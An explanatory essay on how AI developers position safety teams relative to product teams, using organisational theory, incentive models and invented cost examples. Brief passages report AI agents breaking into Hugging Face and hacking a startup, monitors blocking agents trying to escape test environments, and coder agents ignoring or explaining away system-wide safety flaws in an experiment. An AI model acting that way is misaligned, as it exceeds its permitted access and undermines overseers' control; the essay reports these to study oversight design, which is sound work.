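# Where AI developers place their safety teams: priority, independence and friction with product teams

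## Three places for a safety team

Companies that build large AI models employ people whose main job is to find, measure or reduce the harm those models could do. Some test whether a model would help a stranger write malware, while others build the filters and monitors that surround it once it is on sale. Companies give these groups different names, such as alignment, preparedness, safety systems and responsible AI, but all of them are safety teams. The product team is the staff the company judges mainly on building, releasing and selling a system. How the two should relate is an open question even at the largest developers. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, moved its safety teams under a vice president of research and safety, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure*.

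Developers have three basic arrangements to choose from. One is to make safety a precondition, so that work may not go ahead until it meets a stated safety requirement. Paul O'Neill, who ran the aluminium company Alcoa before he became US Treasury secretary, said, "Safety is not a priority at Alcoa, it is a precondition" (ISHN, *Treasury chief gets blunt about safety*). A precondition must be met even in a bad quarter, when a priority can lose to other priorities. O'Neill said people at Alcoa fixed a hazard the same day instead of waiting for next year's budget. Alcoa's lost-workday rate, which measures injuries that keep people off work, fell from 1.86 to 0.23 over his 13 years in charge, according to New Equipment Digest. This evidence comes from one company with no comparison group. Factory injuries are also frequent enough for managers to count, and the worst AI harms will hopefully never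 be.

OpenAI now applies something similar to models. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review required before a model moves from sandboxed research to use by employees, and again before it goes to the public. The company concedes that its requirements slow releases.

In a service arrangement, a separate safety unit advises, tests or builds tools for product teams, which decide what to do with the results. *Managing Risks* (Kaplan and Mikes, 2012) describes a version of this at Hydro One, a Canadian electricity company, where the chief risk officer ran dozens of workshops a year. Employees anonymously scored each risk's impact, its likelihood and the strength of existing controls from 1 to 5, then named an owner for every major risk. The small central group collected information from operating managers, who remained responsible for operations.

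In an embedded arrangement, safety staff work inside the product or research team and usually report to its head. JP Morgan Private Bank did roughly this with its risk managers from 2007, though each had two bosses, one in the business and one in an independent risk function. One risk manager gave Kaplan and Mikes an example of how working closely with the business helped. A portfolio manager would bring three trades, the risk model would show that all three added to the same risk, and nine times out of ten the portfolio manager had not wanted that and sat down to redesign them. The danger is that embedded staff "go native" and start making deals when their job is to question them.

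Kaplan and Mikes tie the choice to how fast the risk changes. Spacecraft obey known physics, so an independent board that meets once or twice a year can keep up. A bank's exposure can change with a single deal, so the risk manager has to work alongside the people making deals. AI development seems to resemble both, so the analogy doesn't settle which arrangement is better. A training run is long and expensive, but the resulting model can surprise its makers in an afternoon.

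### Rank, reporting line, budget and the right to stop

An organisation chart is a poor guide to which of these arrangements a company has, because it does not distinguish four things that can vary separately. The first is the rank of safety among the company's goals, meaning whether managers may trade it against speed and revenue or must satisfy it first. The second is the reporting line, the chain of managers who set a person's tasks, pay and promotion. The third is the source of the budget, which in AI means computing time as well as salaries. The fourth is the right to stop a release, which matters at a release gate, where a model or product waits until a named person or body approves it.

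Engineers who check critical software have long distinguished between kinds of independence. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) lists technical independence (the checkers had no part in writing the software), managerial independence (they choose what to test, how and when) and financial independence (someone outside the programme controls their money). The safety, reliability and quality office at NASA's Johnson Space Center shows why the distinction matters. It looked independent on an organisation chart because it reported to the centre's director, outside the Shuttle programme, but part of the money for its software checking came from the Shuttle programme office.

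Checkers can also work alongside developers without reporting to them. In an older edition of its checking standard, the engineering body IEEE (2005) describes an "integrated" form in which checkers work side by side with developers and join their inspections, but keep their own management and budget. In the "embedded" form, the developers control the checkers' staffing too.

Neither document makes the right to stop a release a separate item. ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard for vehicle electronics, does so according to 42how's summary, which says the strictest level of review must come from a department with separate management, resources and release rights. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers developers of the most capable general-purpose models, defines roles in more detail. The executives who run research and product are responsible for managing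 the risk. An executive who does not run either supports and monitors their work, but has no power under the code's definition of the job to halt a launch. A board committee provides oversight, and an audit function provides assurance. A separate measure covers staff, money, information and computing power. The code presumes that this division of roles is sufficient, but a company may choose another.

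So these features can be combined in different ways. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group is a distinct body but has no veto. It recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the result. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, still refers to the earlier document for how the company governs deployment. At NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, an independent review board gets its power from setting the financial reserve that each project must hold. The reserve ranges from 10% to 20% for a simple extension of an earlier mission and from 50% to 75% for a component that has yet to work on Earth. The laboratory has deferred or cancelled projects that could not cover it.

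An embedded team can also hold a veto. A company could give sole authority to approve releases to an engineer who reports to the head of product, although the job would be uncomfortable. It doesn't need a separate safety unit to announce a strict rule, either. Amelia Glaese, who runs both research and safety at OpenAI, said in August 2026 that staff could not proceed with their workloads until training runs met the new requirements, as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

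### Influence, self-justification and friction

Placement matters for its effects, and each of the three to watch has signs that an outsider could look for.

A safety team has influence when its existence changes decisions. For example, a launch may be delayed after a test result, or the product team may drop a feature. Counting vetoes can be misleading, because a team that never stops anything may be powerless, or it may be so good that nobody brings it bad work. Air Force officials told the National Research Council that the mere presence of a capable checking team gave developers a strong reason to work carefully.

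Self-justification is a unit's tendency to choose work, measures and claims that defend its own budget, role or past decisions. The signs include reports that count reviews held instead of harm prevented, tests that continue years after they last found anything, and risk estimates that rise at budget time. A request for more staff is not evidence either way, since the unit may need them. A unit's value is also hard to measure. The National Research Council's committee warned against judging checkers only by the number of errors they find, because most of their value lies in the exchange with developers. That is a fair point, but an ineffective unit could use the same argument to defend itself.

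Friction means delay, dispute and avoidance between safety and product staff. Days spent waiting for a review are easy to count, but avoidance, where product staff stop telling safety staff what they are building, is harder to see. Some friction is intended. "We tear each other apart," a member of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's board told Kaplan and Mikes, and the process helps engineers see their design from an outside perspective.

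Other friction is simply wasteful. *Adopting Embedded AI Through an Innovation Team* (2026) follows a separate innovation team that built AI tools at a large Norwegian financial firm and the permanent product team that would later own them. The innovation team had no safety role, but a safety team would recognize the problems. Based on 18 interviews, ten days of observation in each team and ten meetings, the study found that the two teams had misaligned roadmaps and different priorities, and did not sit together. In the Air Force's experience, distance also causes delay, because the farther a checking team sits from daily development, the later its findings reach the people who could use them.

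### One launch under each arrangement

Suppose that a company is about to launch a model and the safety team proposes a four-week test. Each week of delay costs $10m. There is a 2% chance that the model has a serious flaw, and the test finds 80% of such flaws in time for a fix. A flaw that reaches the public costs the company $1bn and outsiders another $3bn. (All of these figures are invented.)

The test prevents a disaster with probability 0.02 × 0.80 = 0.016. That saves $16m in expectation if we count only the company's own $1bn loss, and $64m if we count the full $4bn. Suppose the safety team asks for four more weeks, which would raise detection from 80% to 85%. This would increase the probability of preventing a disaster by 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, which is worth $1m to the company and $4m to everyone together.

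| | Cost of delay | Company losses avoided | All losses avoided | Net for the company | Net for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First four weeks | $40m | $16m | $64m | −$24m | +$24m |
| Next four weeks | $40m | $1m | $4m | −$39m | −$36m |
| All eight weeks | $80m | $17m | $68m | −$63m | −$12m |

In a service arrangement, the product head decides whether to run the test. They count only the company's losses, weigh $16m of those against the test's $40m cost, and decline. This requires no malice, because the company doesn't count the outsiders' $3bn when it judges its product head. If the law made the company pay that sum in full, the same person would order the test out of self-interest. As things stand, the safety unit has to persuade the product head or find a chief executive who cares about the $3bn.

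Under a precondition, the first test goes ahead, leaving the company $24m worse off and everyone together $24m better off. A unit that answers only for harm avoided will also ask for the next four weeks of testing, because they prevent $4m of harm and the $40m cost comes out of somebody else's budget. If that unit writes the requirement and sets it at 85% detection, the full eight weeks cost $80m and save $68m, so everyone together would be better off with no test. Someone therefore has to weigh the cost of the requirement, but the people who know most about that cost are usually those whose jobs depend on the requirement.

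Safety staff embedded in the product team, who have worked on the model from the beginning, might run most of the test while the product is still being built. If that cuts the delay to a week and a half, the cost falls to $15m and the product head agrees to the test on company grounds alone. But the saving exceeds the cost only slightly. If loyalty to colleagues, or to the boss who sets their bonuses, leads the staff to soften the test until it finds 70% of flaws, the company's saving drops to $14m and the product head refuses again. Giving the embedded staff a veto would ensure the test went ahead, provided that one of them was willing to use it against their own manager.

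Much depends on the 2% chance of a flaw, a figure nobody would know in a real launch. The four-week test benefits the company if that chance is above 5%, and benefits everyone taken together if it is above 1.25%. Between those two figures, the company's interest conflicts with the public's even if everyone is honest. Outside that range, the two interests agree, so a product head who wants to launch has a reason to say the chance is 1%, and a safety head who wants the test has a reason to say it is 6%. Formal authority, the right to decide, may then matter less than real authority, actual control over the decision, which often lies with whoever has the information.

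The example also simplifies the costs. If customers use a rival's product during the month's delay, the total cost to everyone is less than $40m and the case for the test is stronger. Safety measures can also add running costs. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the monitoring OpenAI introduced after its own models broke into the AI company Hugging Face adds about 20% in computing overhead.

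### The evidence on placement

No one has randomly assigned AI companies to these arrangements and compared the outcomes, so the evidence is indirect, and each kind has its own weakness. Organisational theory deduces what people with given aims and information would do, so its conclusions are only as good as its assumptions. Military doctrine draws on long experience with support units and safety officers, but it consists of instructions, which are poor evidence of practice. Medicine, auditing and banking offer real experiments and large statistical comparisons, which are useful here only if findings about surgeons and loan officers also apply to model developers. Accident inquiries open only after something has gone wrong, so they miss organisations that had the same arrangement and no accident. Interviews can reveal friction that no document records, but the people interviewed have a stake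 in how it is described. Written company rules establish who holds formal authority and little else. Reorganisations change where a safety team sits, but often change the leadership and strategy too, which makes it hard to tell what caused what.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a controlled comparison, though it used AI agents in place of people. A manager agent divided a programming job among eight coder agents, all running on the same model. They had to build a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. It was meant to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less, but no program could do both. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for one built by a single agent. Agents in the team kept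 to their own modules, and when they noticed that the whole system was unsafe, they tended to ignore the problem, explain it away or leave it to others.

Srinivasan and colleagues then tested different ways of assigning responsibility for safety, with about 30 runs for each. Requiring a reviewer to approve each coder's piece did not reliably close the gap, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. Making one of the coders the safety lead, with power to change any file, worked across models when the manager also wrote down the safety requirements before dividing the work. Without the written requirements, having a safety lead was effective on three of the five models and uneven on the other two.

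In the terms used above, an embedded lead with wide authority and a written requirement did better than a series of gates. This is evidence about influence, and a company should be cautious about relying on piecemeal sign-offs. It is hardly evidence about the other two effects, because the agents had no careers or budgets to protect, and the safety lead had no personal relationship to maintain with the coder whose file it had rewritten.

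## What organisational theory says about authority and friction

People who do an organisation's main work have long quarrelled with the specialists who advise them. Management writers call the two groups line and staff, terms borrowed from the army. *The Impact of Intelligence and Experience* (Zais, 1979) distinguishes them by three tests. The first is function, since line officers contribute directly to the organisation's main purpose, while staff officers supply services such as personnel management or legal advice. The second is authority. The chain of command runs through the line posts, so a line manager has authority over every line unit below, while a staff chief has authority only within their own section. The third is whether the organisation labels the post as line or staff.

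Under the test of purpose, the same job can be line at one company and staff at another. Lawyers are staff at a steel company and line at a law firm. A safety team is staff at a company that exists to sell models. It might be line at a company that exists to make AI safe, but only if the chain of command also runs through it.

Staff vary in how much say they have in line managers' decisions. Managers may be free to ignore their advice, may have to hear it before deciding, or may need their agreement. A safety team is working in a service arrangement if managers can decide against its advice, and safety becomes a precondition once they need its agreement.

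### Advisers without command

In *Conflicts Between Staff and Line Managerial Officers* (1950), the sociologist Melville Dalton described conflicts he had studied in three American industrial plants by observing and interviewing managers. The staff were specialists such as engineers and accountants, and much of their job was to change how other people worked. They tended to be younger and better educated than the line managers, with different manners and a stronger sense of belonging to a profession. Foremen who had risen from the shop floor were reluctant to hear from graduates that their methods were wrong.

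Dalton traced the conflict to three conditions: staff officers were openly ambitious, they had to keep proposing changes to show that they were useful, and they needed the approval of senior line managers to get the top staff jobs. The last condition best explains why advisers lose disputes. Line managers ran the machines, knew what was happening on the floor and influenced the advisers' careers, so they could let a proposal lapse without rejecting it. Staff who wanted cooperation learned to bargain for it, for example by overlooking small breaches of the rules.

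This was one observer's account of three factories, and Dalton did not count how often each side won. Some of it also fits AI companies poorly, since safety researchers and product engineers often have the same degrees and are about the same age. The staff specialists' dependence on line managers for promotion applies better, especially to embedded safety staff.

A passage in Acquisition Talk's *Staffs set up a hierarchy within a hierarchy* (2019) describes a bind for staff advisers. If operating officers never accept their recommendations, the advisers have no reason to exist. If an executive follows them, he keeps the legal authority but the judgment is the advisers', and line managers object that the advisers are undermining their authority. Pondy's *Organizational Conflict* (1967) groups disputes between staff and line with labour negotiations and budget rounds, in which groups compete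 for scarce resources. In an AI company those resources would be computing time and the weeks before a launch. If Pondy's classification is right, more courtesy between safety and product teams will help only a little, because each week of testing still delays sales by a week.

Dependence on a boss may also affect what kind of adviser does well. Zais compared 45 company commanders with 47 battalion staff officers in nine US Army battalions. The Army routinely rotated the same people between the two jobs, so differences between the groups probably came from the job. More intelligent company commanders got better ratings from the battalion commander, but more intelligent staff officers got worse ones. More experienced staff officers got better ratings. Zais's explanation is that the staff job rewarded officers for following procedure and acting as an extension of the boss's will. A product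 head who rates embedded safety staff might similarly prefer an engineer who completes the checklist to one who finds a problem that isn't on it. But battalion staff mostly handled training, personnel and supply, and the boss's ratings don't measure who served the battalion best.

### Units that grow apart

In *Organization and environment*, Lawrence and Lorsch (1967) explained friction between units by their different tasks, without appealing to ambition or class resentment. Units with different tasks come to think differently, and they should. A production manager has to get today's batch out, while a research chemist may wait years for a result. Lawrence and Lorsch called this difference in thinking differentiation, and the quality of cooperation between units integration.

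They compared ten American firms: six in plastics, two in packaged foods and two in containers. They measured differentiation by how formal each unit's structure was, how far ahead its members looked, which goals they cared about, and whether they focused more on tasks or relationships. To measure integration, they had managers rate how well each pair of units worked together. They measured performance by changes in profits and sales over five years, and by the share of sales from new products.

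The podcast Talking About Organizations summarises the main result of Lawrence and Lorsch's companion article: a firm's economic performance depends on achieving as much differentiation (how much its units differ) and integration (how well they cooperate) as its environment requires. In plastics, where products changed quickly, the better performers had units that differed more and also cooperated better. The best plastics firm scored 10.7 for differentiation and the best container firm 5.7, though their integration scores were almost the same. Getting such different units to cooperate takes work, and about 22% of the plastics firm's managers had the job of coordinating units, compared with 17% at the best food firm and none at the best container firm. The managers who did this well had an outlook between those of the units they coordinated, drew their influence from expertise, and brought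 disagreements into the open.

Ten firms is a small sample, and the causation could run the other way, because people may cooperate better when profits are rising. Still, the result is a reason not to reduce friction by making the safety team think like the product team. Embedding might do that by accident. A service arrangement preserves the difference in thinking, but on this account it needs a good number of people who understand how both teams work. A precondition for release also preserves the difference, but a company may be tempted to rely on the release gate to connect the teams. The gate can stop a launch, but people still have to explain to engineers why a test result is worrying.

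*Adopting Embedded AI Through an Innovation Team* describes how poor integration affects daily work. The seven-person innovation team at the Norwegian financial firm was deliberately separate. One member said that if the team had to maintain what it built, "the innovation curve" would "flatten out". The team also had its own data scientists, who had previously served the firm's software teams as "internal consultants". Having them on the team removed the wait that one participant called the biggest obstacle in a large organisation.

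Because the teams were separate, the innovation team then depended on the product team to approve changes to the product team's code. The innovators worked on the AI project full-time, but it was not on the product team's roadmap, and one product team member hoped to spend perhaps 10% of their time on AI. At least one innovator was stuck waiting for an approval, and in a retrospective the team wrote that the collaboration "felt a bit like a cold shoulder sometimes". The innovators also caused problems for the product team. They connected an AI component to an application that financial advisers used every day, and the advisers noticed disruptions. The two product managers had been holding status meetings, but the developers had barely spoken to one another.

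One member of the product team said that moving the team to the floor below the innovators changed nothing. The researchers concluded that what matters is whether the specific people who depend on each other sit together. The innovators also tried to behave like guests, calling themselves "tourists" and sharing plans before acting on them. A safety team could do the same up to a point, but it will sometimes have to get involved uninvited. The fieldwork ended before the planned handover, so it provides evidence about friction but doesn't show whether the product team ever adopted the tool.

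### Who decides and who knows

Neither study explains when a boss will follow advice. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models this problem mathematically. A boss and a subordinate can choose from several projects, which all look the same until somebody investigates. At least one would be terrible. Investigating takes effort, and each person decides how much to put in. The boss learns everything about the projects with probability E, and otherwise learns nothing. The subordinate does the same with probability e.

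If the boss learns the truth, she picks her favourite project, which is worth B to her. If only the subordinate learns it, he recommends his own favourite, which is worth b to him. She accepts, because choosing blindly could be much worse. He then has real authority without any formal authority. If neither learns anything, they do nothing. On average, his favourite is worth αB to her and her favourite is worth βb to him, where α and β are at most 1 and measure how well their interests agree. Before subtracting the cost of looking, they can therefore expect

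- for the boss: EB + (1 − E)eαB
- for the subordinate: Eβb + (1 − E)eb

The subordinate's work makes a difference only when the boss has learned nothing, so an increase in e is worth (1 − E)b to him. If she gives him the formal right to decide, she can no longer overrule him, and an increase in e is worth (1 − βE)b. With E = 0.6 and β = 0.5, for example, the reward for looking rises from 0.4b to 0.7b, so he will look harder.

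The boss pays for this by losing control. Suppose that B = 1, that she keeps looking just as hard, and that e rises from 0.4 to 0.7. If α = 0.5, she expects 0.68 when she decides and 0.53 when he does, so she should keep the decision. If α = 0.9, she expects 0.74 when she decides and 0.81 when he does, so she should give it away. (The numbers are invented, and leave out her cost of looking.)

In a service arrangement, the product head is the boss and the safety team is the subordinate. The team is likely to have the most real authority when the product head is overloaded or in a hurry, because both make it harder for her to investigate. It is likely to put in less effort when it expects her to overrule it. If the two sides want very different things, the team may also tell her less because it fears how she will use the information.

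The model assumes that nothing happens when nobody knows anything. That assumption fails badly at an AI company with a launch date and a competitor, where the product ships anyway. A product head who knows nothing about an AI model's dangers has no need to defer to the safety team, because she can go ahead with her existing plan. Haste therefore weakens the safety team, although it strengthens the subordinate in the model. A release gate restores the model's default, because nothing ships without approval. This seems to me the best theoretical argument for making approval a precondition of release, and it holds even if the person who gives approval has no special wisdom.

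Requiring the safety head's approval before release reverses the roles. She has the formal right to decide, but the product team knows the model better, so she may end up approving whatever it shows her. Aghion and Tirole point out that company directors and outside thesis examiners who get involved only once they receive the documents usually have to accept them. A safety head who first hears about a model when the final report arrives is in the same position, so she needs access while the work is going on.

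Embedding safety staff in product teams makes it easier for them to learn what is happening. It should also bring the two sides' interests closer together, which raises α, because a product head has more reason to trust people whose aims she shares. But α also rises if the safety staff come to want what she wants, in which case they would have a lot of real authority but no reason to use it to oppose a launch.

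### Paying for what can be counted

Aghion and Tirole mostly leave pay out of their model, but it is central to Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). The paper considers a worker whose job has several parts, only some of which the employer can measure. In its best-known example, a teacher paid for test scores may work harder on what the test covers and neglect students' curiosity and clear writing.

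In their model, the employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus at rate a on measured output. Because measurement is noisy, the bonus makes the worker's income risky, and the employer has to compensate the worker for that risk. For a single task the compensation is ½ra²σ², where r is the worker's dislike of risk and σ² is the variance of the noise. A given bonus rate therefore costs the employer more when the measure is noisier, and the best rate is zero for a task that nobody can measure.

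Suppose an engineer has 40 hours a week to divide between shipping features, which the company can count, and looking for rare failures, which it can't, and finds both equally tiring. If only shipping earns a bonus, say $20 an hour, an engineer who cares only about pay will spend all 40 hours shipping. Under a flat salary, the same engineer has no reason to prefer either task and may as well divide the time as the company asks. So the company may do better with no bonus, even though it can measure shipping.

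The developer could also split the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that an employer should put easily measured tasks in one job and tasks that are hard to measure in another, and pay strong incentives only in the first. They also find that each task should be one person's responsibility. This counts against the slogan that safety is everyone's job, and it fits the experiment by Srinivasan and colleagues, in which AI coders left problems with the whole system for others to solve.

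A service arrangement splits the jobs this way, but it works less well if the company rewards its safety team for the number of reviews completed, because the same distortion returns inside the team. Embedded staff can be specialists too, but their boss's pay may depend on shipping, and a promotion works much like a bonus. A precondition replaces the incentive with a rule. Holmstrom and Milgrom expect employers to rely on such constraints when they can't assess performance. But a rule also has to be tied to something that can be checked, and engineers may put their effort into passing the required test.

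The assumption that the tasks compete for attention is only partly true of AI. Work that makes an AI system follow instructions reliably can make it both safer and easier to sell, and then rewarding one also helps the other. Many safety researchers also chose the work because they care about it, and would do some of it without a bonus. The model fits best where safety work produces nothing that a customer would notice, such as a search for dangerous abilities that finds none.

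### Two advocates and a judge

In *Advocates* (1999), the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole explain why it can be cheaper to hire two partisans than one neutral investigator. Suppose that a company has a launch plan and could either loosen its safeguards or tighten them. Evidence for each change may exist. A search in one direction costs $10,000 worth of effort and has a 25% chance of finding something. If evidence turns up on both sides, it cancels out and the plan stands. The company can see the final decision but not how hard anyone looked, so it can only pay according to the decision. (The figures are invented, but the reasoning is Dewatripont and Tirole's.)

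The company could give a single investigator a bonus if the plan changes. The first search raises the chance of a change from zero to 25%. A second search, in the other direction, raises it only to 37.5% (2 × 0.25 × 0.75), because it may cancel out what the first one found. Each search costs the investigator $10,000, so the bonus has to be $10,000 ÷ 0.125 = $80,000 to make the second one worthwhile. On average, the company pays 0.375 × $80,000 = $30,000 for two searches that cost the investigator $20,000.

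With two advocates, each gets a bonus only if the plan changes in the direction they argue for, which happens with probability 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. A bonus of about $53,300 is enough to make each of them search, and the company pays $20,000 on average for the same two searches. The advantage of using advocates grows as evidence becomes easier to find. Once each search has a 50% chance of success, a second search by the neutral investigator doesn't make a change any more likely, so no bonus of this kind will persuade them to do it.

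An embedded team that has to make the case both for and against a launch resembles the single investigator. We should expect it to stop looking once it has a good case for one side, and its boss will usually prefer the case for launching. A service arrangement has two advocates, but the product head is both one of them and the judge. A precondition has the same problem in reverse if the safety team both argues that an AI system is dangerous and rules on the question. Under the theoretical model, it would therefore be better for both teams to argue their case before someone who answers for the whole outcome, which none of the three arrangements guarantees.

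A neutral judge may be hard to find, since a chief executive who needs revenue to pay for the next model is not neutral. The two sides are also unequal in a way the example leaves out, because the product team holds the training records and can keep quiet about the worst ones. Lawyers in many courts can demand the other side's documents, and a safety team would need a similar right. Rewarding advocates for winning also gives them a reason to exaggerate, which matters more when the judge can't check the evidence.

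### Matching the arrangement to the risk

Kaplan and Mikes start from the kind of risk a company faces. Some risks are preventable and bring no benefit, such as fraud or a skipped procedure, and for those they recommend rules and audits. Others are the price of doing something worthwhile. For these they describe three kinds of risk function:

| Risk function | Example | Conditions that suit it |
|---|---|---|
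| Independent experts | The review board at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory | Long, expensive projects with high risks that change slowly |
| Facilitators | The small central group at Hydro One | A stable business in which risks build up unnoticed from many separate decisions, and no central group knows enough to manage them |
| Embedded experts | Risk managers at JP Morgan Private Bank | Risks that can change with a single deal |

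Only the review board comes close to a precondition, because its projects must hold the reserve it sets. Kaplan and Mikes based these conditions on case studies and did not test what would happen if, for example, the bank used facilitators.

Different parts of a large AI developer's work suit different safety arrangements. A board that meets at set points suits training runs, while AI agents working on customers' computers call for an expert close to the product team. Risks can also build up unnoticed when dozens of teams each give a model access to one more tool, and a workshop that brings those teams together might find a risky combination that none of them had considered. A company of this size may therefore have no single best place for its safety team. It could need one person to review work at set points and another to work as an engineer in the product team.

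Preventable risks are simpler. Nobody gains much from leaving a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) on an unprotected server, so developers lose little by strictly forbidding it and have little to debate.

### Agreeing on a limit in advance

All of these arrangements still leave people arguing about individual launches. Google found a way to avoid much of that argument in a different area, keeping its services running. Its book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) explains that the company judged developers on how quickly they released features and reliability engineers on whether the service stayed up. Most failures follow a change to the system, so the two groups had strong reason to fight over each release.

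Google's answer was the error budget. Product managers set a target for each service, such as 99.9% availability, which allows 43.2 minutes of failure in 30 days. A monitoring system that neither side controls measures how much of this budget the service has used. While some of it remains, developers may release what they like. Once it is used up, releases stop, apart from urgent fixes, until the service is back within its target.

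Developers and reliability engineers still have to negotiate the target, but they do it once, before anyone knows whose release it will stop. Developers then have a reason to restrain careless colleagues, who would use up the minutes of downtime they all share. The reliability engineers can't keep asking for more caution either, because an unused budget suggests that releases could go faster. The company gets a rule as firm as a precondition without needing someone to judge each release.

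An AI company could do the same for harms that are frequent and easy to count, such as how often a model gives a customer false medical advice. McGregor and Hostetler (2023) propose something close to this in *Data-Centric Governance*. They would turn each requirement into a dataset and a test, and run the test after every change to the system. If a company waits until just before launch to test, they argue, a failure forces it to choose between months of delay and launching without a fix. They would also set the thresholds for acceptable performance early, because people who already have a working system tend to define acceptable as whatever it can achieve.

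McGregor and Hostetler still want a separate verification team to keep the test data hidden from the engineers, who could otherwise tune the system to the test, even without meaning to. They illustrate this with two fictional companies, so their argument about good design is not supported by results.

Error budgets work badly for rare catastrophes, partly because nobody can measure how much of the budget is left. Suppose a company will accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster per release. After 50 releases without a disaster, the true chance could still be almost 6%, at the 95% confidence level. The company would need about 3,000 such releases to show that it had met its limit. That figure assumes every release carries the same risk, which is unlikely when each model can do more than the last.

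The penalty also comes too late. A service that goes down can be restored, and a pause in releases gives engineers time to repair it. If a model has helped someone make a biological weapon, pausing releases doesn't undo the harm. Disasters also can't be added up the way minutes of downtime can. Ten four-minute failures are about as bad as one 40-minute failure, but no number of quiet months makes a catastrophe acceptable.

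A company could instead set a budget for warning signs, such as the number of times its monitors block an agent trying to escape its test environment. Blocked attempts are frequent enough to count, but nobody knows how many correspond to one disaster, so the safety and product teams would end up arguing about that number.

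## Why safety units come to justify themselves

People who argue over a safety limit usually have a stake in where it is set. A safety team that wants releases to pause after fewer warning signs may be right about the danger, but its salaries, computing time and reputation also depend on the decision. This can affect its members' judgment even if they are honest. Writers on organisations have described at least four ways in which a unit can gradually come to defend itself, and a remedy for one may not work for another.

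### Budgets, rules, outsiders and past decisions

The naval historian C. Northcote Parkinson made the budget explanation famous in a satirical essay of 1955. He argued that an overworked official will ask for two subordinates rather than resign or share the work with a colleague, who would be a rival, and that the larger staff then make work for one another. He noted that between 1914 and 1928 the number of large warships in the British navy fell by about two-thirds, while the number of Admiralty officials rose by 78%.

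In *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), Anthony Downs distinguished officials who want power or security for themselves from those he called zealots, who sincerely believe in a policy and want more resources for it. Safety teams probably attract many zealots in this sense. Someone who thinks the next model could kill people will ask for a bigger budget and believe the request is justified.

People defend pointless rules even when doing so won't increase their budget. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1940 that organisations train and reward staff for following rules until staff care more about the rules than about their purpose. One of his examples was Bernt Balchen, the pilot on Admiral Byrd's Antarctic expedition. US officials refused him citizenship because the expedition had interrupted his five years of continuous residence. Drew Rae, who studies workplace safety at Griffith University,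 told a similar story in *How to reduce safety clutter*, an episode of the podcast Safety Labs by Slice. A manager had to confirm that a site complied with all ten of his company's safety rules. Nobody there was working at height, so he had someone put up a ladder to let him check the rule about heights.

Other structures survive because outsiders expect them. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that such structures bring an organisation legitimacy and resources whether or not they help with the work. Managers then keep them separate from daily work, which sociologists call decoupling. Rae sees decoupling in companies' safety manuals, which are written for auditors. Researchers who tracked access to the electronic files found that hardly anyone outside the safety department opened them.

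Finally, people defend what they have already decided. In an experiment by Barry Staw (1976), 240 business students played a company's finance chief. Some chose which of two divisions would receive $10m for research, learned how it had performed, and then divided another $20m between the two. Students whose chosen division had done badly gave it about $13m, while the other groups gave about $8m to $9.5m. The students had no real money or career at stake, whereas a safety researcher who has spent a year building a test has both at stake, and so has more reason to keep running it.

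These explanations can be told apart by what makes a unit drop a useless test. A unit that is protecting its budget should drop the test once it can do so without losing jobs, while one that follows rules out of habit would still keep it. If the test exists to reassure outsiders, it will last as long as customers or regulators ask about it, whoever runs the unit. If the unit is committed to a past decision, that commitment should weaken when the person who made the decision leaves.

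### Niskanen's budget-maximising unit

In *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968), the economist William Niskanen turned the budget explanation into a mathematical model. He assumed that the head of a government bureau wants the largest possible budget. Even a public-spirited official may want this, because changing things takes money. The bureau offers its sponsor a set amount of work for a set budget, and the sponsor can only accept or refuse the whole package. The sponsor accepts as long as the work as a whole is worth the budget.

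Suppose that a safety unit runs Q large tests a year. Together they are worth 10Q − Q² to the company, in millions of dollars, and each costs $6m. (These figures are invented.)

| Tests | Benefit | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $9m | $6m | $3m |
| 2 | $16m | $12m | $4m |
| 3 | $21m | $18m | $3m |
| 4 | $24m | $24m | $0 |
| 5 | $25m | $30m | −$5m |

The company does best with two tests, where the benefit of slightly more testing, 10 − 2Q, equals its cost of 6. The unit's head wants the largest budget the company will accept, which is where total benefit equals total cost. This happens when 10Q − Q² = 6Q, so Q = 4. The third and fourth tests cost $12m and add only $8m of benefit, but the unit doesn't offer the first two on their own. Friedman explains in *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets* that a bureau manages this by exaggerating what any smaller amount of work would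 cost.

An efficiency review would find nothing wrong, because each test costs no more than it has to and the waste comes from running too many. If the minimum cost fell to $3m a test, the unit could overspend on each one. Its budget would peak at five tests, for which the company would pay $25m although they could be run for $15m, and the unit would have no reason to look for the $10m in savings. Niskanen also expected bureaus to promote demand for their work by citing needs that must be met regardless of cost. Risk estimates that rise at budget time would fit that prediction.

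Most objections concern the sponsor. *Bureaucracy and public economics* points out that Niskanen's early theory assumed a passive sponsor, who accepts or rejects proposals without carefully examining the alternatives. Conybeare's *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition* notes that the result holds only if the bureau can extract the full value of each unit of work from its sponsor. A chief executive who could buy tests one at a time, at $6m each, would stop at two. Miller and Moe modelled the budget as a bargain between bureau and legislature, and found that a bureau that wants a bigger budget doesn't necessarily produce too much, because the outcome depends on how the legislature chooses to oversee it. An AI company's chief executive can also ask the product head what the tests are worth, and will probably get a low estimate.

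According to adambrown.info's *Niskanen bureaucrats and politicians*, Niskanen later revised his theory to say that officials maximise their discretionary budget, the difference between what they receive and what the work costs. In the example, that difference is largest at two tests, which are worth $16m and cost $12m. The revised theory therefore predicts the right amount of testing, funded at $4m more than it costs.

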